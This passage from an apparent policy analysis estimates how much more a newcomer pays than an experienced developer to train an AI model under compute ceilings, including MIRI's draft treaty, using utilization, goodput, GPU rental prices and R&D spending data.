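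Repeated steps appear on neither list. The general rule is to include whatever contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests counting a redone step once. But developers must also include any computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, and a step lost in a crash did update the parameters before the crash, so it may count too. Both readings give nearly the same total for a well-run job, since Google repeated only about 4.5% of Gemini 2.5's steps.

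### How MIRI's draft agreement counts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, has drafted a treaty that would set a hard limit on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a model that existed before the agreement.

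The draft counts "mathematical operations done". A developer would calculate both the plain number of operations and their 16-bit equivalent, and report the higher figure, so an 8-bit operation counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two. As in the EU, low precision makes training cheaper but doesn't allow more operations under the ceiling.

Neither the definitions nor the article on training limits mentions recomputed or repeated work. A literal reading of "done" includes both, which is the opposite of the Commission's rule on recomputation. Under that reading, a team that recomputed the whole forward pass would get only 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP of real training out of its 10^24. Reflection avoided recomputation while pre-training Beam but used it throughout reinforcement learning on long texts, so the same developer could gain or lose from this wording at different stages.

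The articles don't mention failed runs either. The limit applies to each training run, so a team that started again from scratch would probably get the full allowance again, while one that resumed from a checkpoint would have only what remained. But the definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", so inspectors might count a long series of trial runs as one run. That would matter most to newcomers, who have the most to try out. Hugging Face's trial runs for SmolLM3 used 42% as many GPU-hours as the final run. If a team had to fit its trial and final runs under 10^24 in the same proportions, about 7 × 10^23 would be left for the final model.

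The draft also limits capacity, but only to detect violations. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 50% utilization of the FP8 peak, which they call "realistic but optimistic". That is very optimistic because half of the FP8 peak equals the entire BF16 peak. At 52% of the BF16 peak, Rotaru's best result on a small server, the times would be 14 days and nearly four years.

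An optimistic utilization figure makes sense for preventing cheating, since a cheat may be skilled, but less sense for budgeting. Scher and colleagues use the same 50% to estimate what well-known models cost to train. A team that achieved 14% of the BF16 peak would pay about seven times those estimates.

### The bill at current prices

Prices for AI chips rose steeply in 2026. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the implied rental price on 28 November was $10.85 per GPU-hour for the B300 and $2.95 for the older H100. The table uses these prices for both teams.

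| Ceiling | GPU-hours on B300s, 36% and 14% of peak | Cost on B300s, 36% and 14% | Cost on H100s, 36% and 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.34 million and 0.88 million | $3.7 million and $9.6 million | $2.3 million and $5.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.4 million and 8.8 million | $37 million and $96 million | $23 million and $59 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 34 million and 88 million | $370 million and $960 million | $230 million and $590 million |

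The dollar figures are rough. EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind its prices. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of $5.45 in November for a group of recent chips. That price would halve the B300 bills, but the group includes a gaming card that is much cheaper to rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that even for the same chip, the H100, the mid-October price was $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 in a sample of advertised rates. S&P Global Energy, which launched its own daily price assessments for GPU rental, says prices are hard to compare because chip generation, provider, type of service and contract differ. A team that rents thousands of chips for months will also negotiate its own rate.

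The cost ratio between the two teams doesn't depend on the price, as long as both pay the same. But timing can matter as much as skill. Since January, rents have risen 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A first-time team that spent those months preparing to use its B200s more efficiently may have paid more than if it had started in January and used them less efficiently.

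At the November prices, BF16 operations cost 38% less on the H100 than on the B300. The B300 compares better for teams that need its larger memory. For a first-time team with a standard model, though, an older chip with mature software looks attractive on both price and risk.

The table also leaves out the later stages of training, which use the chips less efficiently. In Beam's training on longer texts, the median MFU was 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI's researchers assume an MFU of 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another. If a tenth of the 10^25 operations went into reinforcement learning at 5% of peak, they would take 2.5 million GPU-hours and raise the experienced team's bill by 62%. If the newcomer were no worse at this stage, its bill would rise by only 18%, and the ratio between the bills would fall from 2.6 to 1.9.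 No experienced developer has published a figure that would show whether the newcomer is worse at reinforcement learning.

### Why 2.6 overstates the effect of experience

The 36% comes mainly from dense models on chips whose software had already matured. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model trained on a new chip, mostly in 16-bit precision. An experienced company can also get low utilization in those conditions, as Microsoft did when it started at 9.9% on an unfamiliar chip. Dividing 36% by 14% therefore counts the effects of the model type, the chip and the number format as effects of inexperience.

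A fairer comparison is with what an experienced team would have delivered with a mixture-of-experts model on similar hardware. Nobody has published such a run, but three substitutes put bounds on the result. In the first two rows, the experienced team has a goodput of 93%, the middle of the range that Google, Meta and ByteDance report.

| Assumed experienced team | Delivered share of BF16 peak | Newcomer's cost relative to it: Beam's whole run (14%) | Newcomer's cost relative to it: Beam after its first fixes (17%) |
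|---|---|---|---|
| Same steady MFU as Beam (21%) | 20% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| NVIDIA's benchmark speed on the same chip, halved to remove the 8-bit advantage (31%) | 29% | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, whole run | 33% | 2.4 times | 2.0 times |

The top row is based on the assumption that Beam's low MFU was entirely due to the chip and the model, which leaves downtime and slow restarts as Reflection's only losses from inexperience. This understates the effect of inexperience, since Reflection's engineers found several avoidable losses in their own code. The bottom row overstates it, because DeepSeek trained on a well-understood chip and did part of its arithmetic in 8 bits, so some of its lead has nothing to do with Beam's engineers. The NVIDIA row uses the right chip, but its figure comes from a short benchmark by the chip's maker, and few developers would match that over weeks.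 An experienced developer on the B300 would probably have had an MFU between 21% and 31%. At the midpoint of 26%, it would achieve 24% of peak, and the newcomer would pay 1.7 times as much.

Reflection's fixes raised its goodput to 92.3%. The last column combines that goodput with the whole run's average MFU of 18%. Using that average is slightly pessimistic, because a job that crashes less often also spends less time getting back to full speed. Against the midpoint, the multiplier falls from 1.7 to 1.5. The fixes almost closed the goodput gap, so nearly all of the remaining gap is in MFU.

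Two comparisons of dense-model training provide a separate check. Apertus had an MFU within a factor of about 1.4 of Llama 3's on the same generation of GPU, and ByteDance's private software was 1.34 times as fast as the public version on 12,288 chips. Neither figure includes downtime. Both are consistent with a multiplier in the lower half of the range for a newcomer training a standard model on a familiar chip.

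All of this rests heavily on one well-prepared newcomer, and a weaker team might deliver much less than 14%.

### Costs that utilization leaves out

Utilization figures describe one successful run, but developing a model costs much more than that run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of released models' final runs with three companies' total spending on R&D compute. OpenAI's figures are an estimate for 2024. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

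| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The shares are uncertain. Denain and Wu converted operations into dollars with the standard formula, without a separate term for goodput, and assumed an MFU of 15–35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. If the two Chinese companies got less of their hardware's peak performance than that, their final runs cost more and took a larger share. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share would be 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the research spending still includes them.

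These shares change what the multiplier means for a newcomer's whole budget. Let s be the final run's share of an experienced developer's budget, m the newcomer's multiplier on the final run, and r its multiplier on everything else. The whole project then costs the newcomer

$$T = s\,m + (1 - s)\,r$$

times as much. With m at 1.7 and r at 1, T is 1.16 at MiniMax's share and 1.07 at OpenAI's. A gap that adds 70% to the final run adds only 7–16% to the project if the research costs the same.

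The value of r therefore matters more than that of m, and it could plausibly be high or low. The newcomer's experiments also run on badly tuned code, which would push r above 1. But small experiments rarely fail, so they would avoid most of the downtime, and the newcomer can skip experiments that others have already done. If it needed only half the leader's research, T would be 0.77 at MiniMax's share, and the whole project would cost less than the leader's despite the less efficient final run.

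A company that learns from the leaders should put a larger share of its spending into final runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax may also have caught up another way, since Anthropic reported that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with the Claude models. With only three companies and wide error bars, the evidence doesn't settle whether followers save on research. The data also measure spending, not operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they make up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

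**Abandoned runs.** Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, after using a fraction f of the chip time of a full run. The team then expects p/(1 − p) failures before it succeeds, so failed attempts add

$$f \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

to the cost. If one attempt in three fails a quarter of the way through, they add 12.5%. If half fail at that point, they add 25%, or $24 million on the newcomer's $96 million bill. Nobody knows the real values of p and f for newcomers. Microsoft's one collapsed run cost 15 days, a fifth of the length of the run that followed, so an extra 25% is not far-fetched.

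Published accounts don't include staff salaries. If a newcomer employed 30 engineers at $500,000 a year each, they would cost $7.5 million over six months. That is 8% of the newcomer's chip bill at a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, but almost 80% at 10^24. Below some ceiling, the time a newcomer's engineers take matters more to its costs than the GPU-hours they waste.

Renting 6,144 B300s at $10.85 per GPU-hour costs $1.6 million a day, whether or not they train anything. A month's delay to find bad cables and faulty servers would cost $48 million, half as much as the final run. A team can avoid much of this cost by renting in stages or by agreeing with the provider that payment starts only after the cluster passes its tests.

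MIRI's draft treaty would also add delays. At 14% of peak, a cluster of 6,144 B300s passes 10^22 FLOP in 86 minutes, so even a full-scale rehearsal would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The treaty's technical body would approve in advance a set of small changes that developers could make during the run. Reflection's relaunch with many fixes at once might well have gone beyond such a set. A week's wait for a new approval would cost $11 million in rent and offset part of the benefit of learning during the run. An experienced team would lose less to these rules because it arrives with its fixes already made.

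### How the level of the ceiling changes the gap

The table of bills uses the same two utilization figures for every ceiling, but a higher ceiling needs more chips, which means more interruptions. To separate that effect from the MFU gap, the following calculation assumes that both teams use B300s at an MFU of 25%, rent enough to finish in 60 days if nothing breaks, and have one interruption per 30,000 GPU-hours.

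The teams differ only in how much training time they lose per interruption. The experienced team loses 17 minutes, the upper limit from Llama 3. The first-time team loses 100 minutes, based on Beam, which lost 65 minutes of goodput per recovery and the equivalent of roughly 35 more minutes of normal training as it slowly returned to full speed.

| Ceiling | Chips | Time between interruptions | Newcomer's extra cost from interruptions | Total multiplier with an MFU gap of 1.25 |
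|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 340 | 87 hours | 2% | 1.3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,400 | 8.7 hours | 15% | 1.4 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 34,300 | 52 minutes | 120% | 2.7 |

The MFU gap of 1.25 comes from dividing 26%, the midpoint for an experienced team on this chip, by Beam's steady 21%. The same calculation for a cluster of Beam's size gives a multiplier of 1.6, close to the 1.7 from the measured figures.

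At MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, interruptions hardly matter. The remaining difference between experienced and first-time teams is the speed of their code, and a newcomer training a standard model on a few hundred chips can copy most of what makes that code fast. The factor of 1.25 is probably too high for such a run, because MLPerf benchmark entrants using the same packaged software came within 6% of one another on systems of up to one rack. It could be too low for an unusual architecture.

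In the bottom row, with a failure every 52 minutes, even the experienced team would train only about three-quarters of the time, and it would probably adopt something like Google's method of continuing on the remaining chips. The newcomer has a simpler option, which is to rent fewer chips for longer. On 10,000 chips it would be interrupted every three hours. Counting interruptions alone, it would then spend only 18% more than the experienced team does on 34,300 chips, or about 1.5 times as much with the MFU gap included. However, its run would take around 320 days, compared with 79 for the experienced team.

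That trade is more acceptable under a compute ceiling than without one, because a newcomer that takes ten months to reach the ceiling still ends up with as much training as the leaders, though perhaps with older methods and data.

Faster chips have the same effect as a lower ceiling. If chips doubled in speed and failed as often as they do now, the extra cost of interruptions at 10^26 would fall from 120% to 68%. Failures may get worse, though, since the H100 had more memory errors than the A100, and one fault in NVIDIA's newest racks can disable 72 GPUs.

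Choosing an older chip widens the newcomer's gap to the experienced team but can lower the newcomer's total cost. At 10^25, a 60-day run needs 7,800 H100s instead of 3,400 B300s, and the newcomer's extra cost from interruptions rises from 15% to 34%. But H100 time is so much cheaper that the newcomer would still pay less in total, about $47 million compared with $64 million at the same MFU. A newcomer should give more weight to the total cost than to the gap.

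The ceiling may change over time. *Keep the Future Human* would let the international agency lower the limit to offset better algorithms. MIRI's draft would let the technical body propose new thresholds or, in an emergency, change them immediately for 30 days. A cut from 10^25 to 10^24 would reduce everyone's chip costs by a factor of ten and remove nearly all of the newcomer's disadvantage from failures. Regulators who want to keep newcomers out would have to rely on monitoring, because the lower limit would make catching up easier.

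### Low, central and high estimates

The estimates below assume a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP that counts operations, a mixture-of-experts model, and about 6,000 B300s at $10.85 per GPU-hour. They cover the chip time for the final run, and the high case also includes one source of waste outside that run.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Experienced team delivers | 20% of peak, because the chip and model limit everyone to Beam's steady MFU | 24% of peak, midway between Beam's steady MFU and NVIDIA's adjusted speed | 33% of peak, as DeepSeek-V3 did |
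| Newcomer delivers | 17% of peak, because it makes its fixes before the run | 14% of peak, because it makes its fixes during the run, as Reflection did | 14% of peak |
| Abandoned attempts | No more than the experienced team has | No more than the experienced team has | Add 25% to the newcomer's chip time |
| Experienced team's bill | $69 million | $55 million | $41 million |
| Newcomer's bill | $81 million | $96 million | $120 million |

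The low case requires a rehearsal at close to full scale, and the multiplier doesn't include its cost. A day on 6,144 chips costs $1.6 million, so a week-long rehearsal would cost almost as much as the $12 million difference between the two teams' bills. The rehearsal is still worth the money if it prevents a slow start, since the newcomer's bill is $15 million higher in the central case than in the low case.

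The central case is the best guess for a capable first-time team that has experienced people and good contacts and chooses a new chip and a mixture-of-experts design. With a standard dense model on a familiar chip, 1.4 would be more likely. A team without those people and contacts could well be closer to 3. The cost can exceed even the high case, because a team that never completes a run spends money without reaching the ceiling.

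If the ceiling counted chip capacity instead, the newcomer would pay the same as the experienced team, but the multipliers would reduce the training its model receives. The newcomer's model would get about 59% as much training as the experienced team's in the central case and about 83% in the low case.
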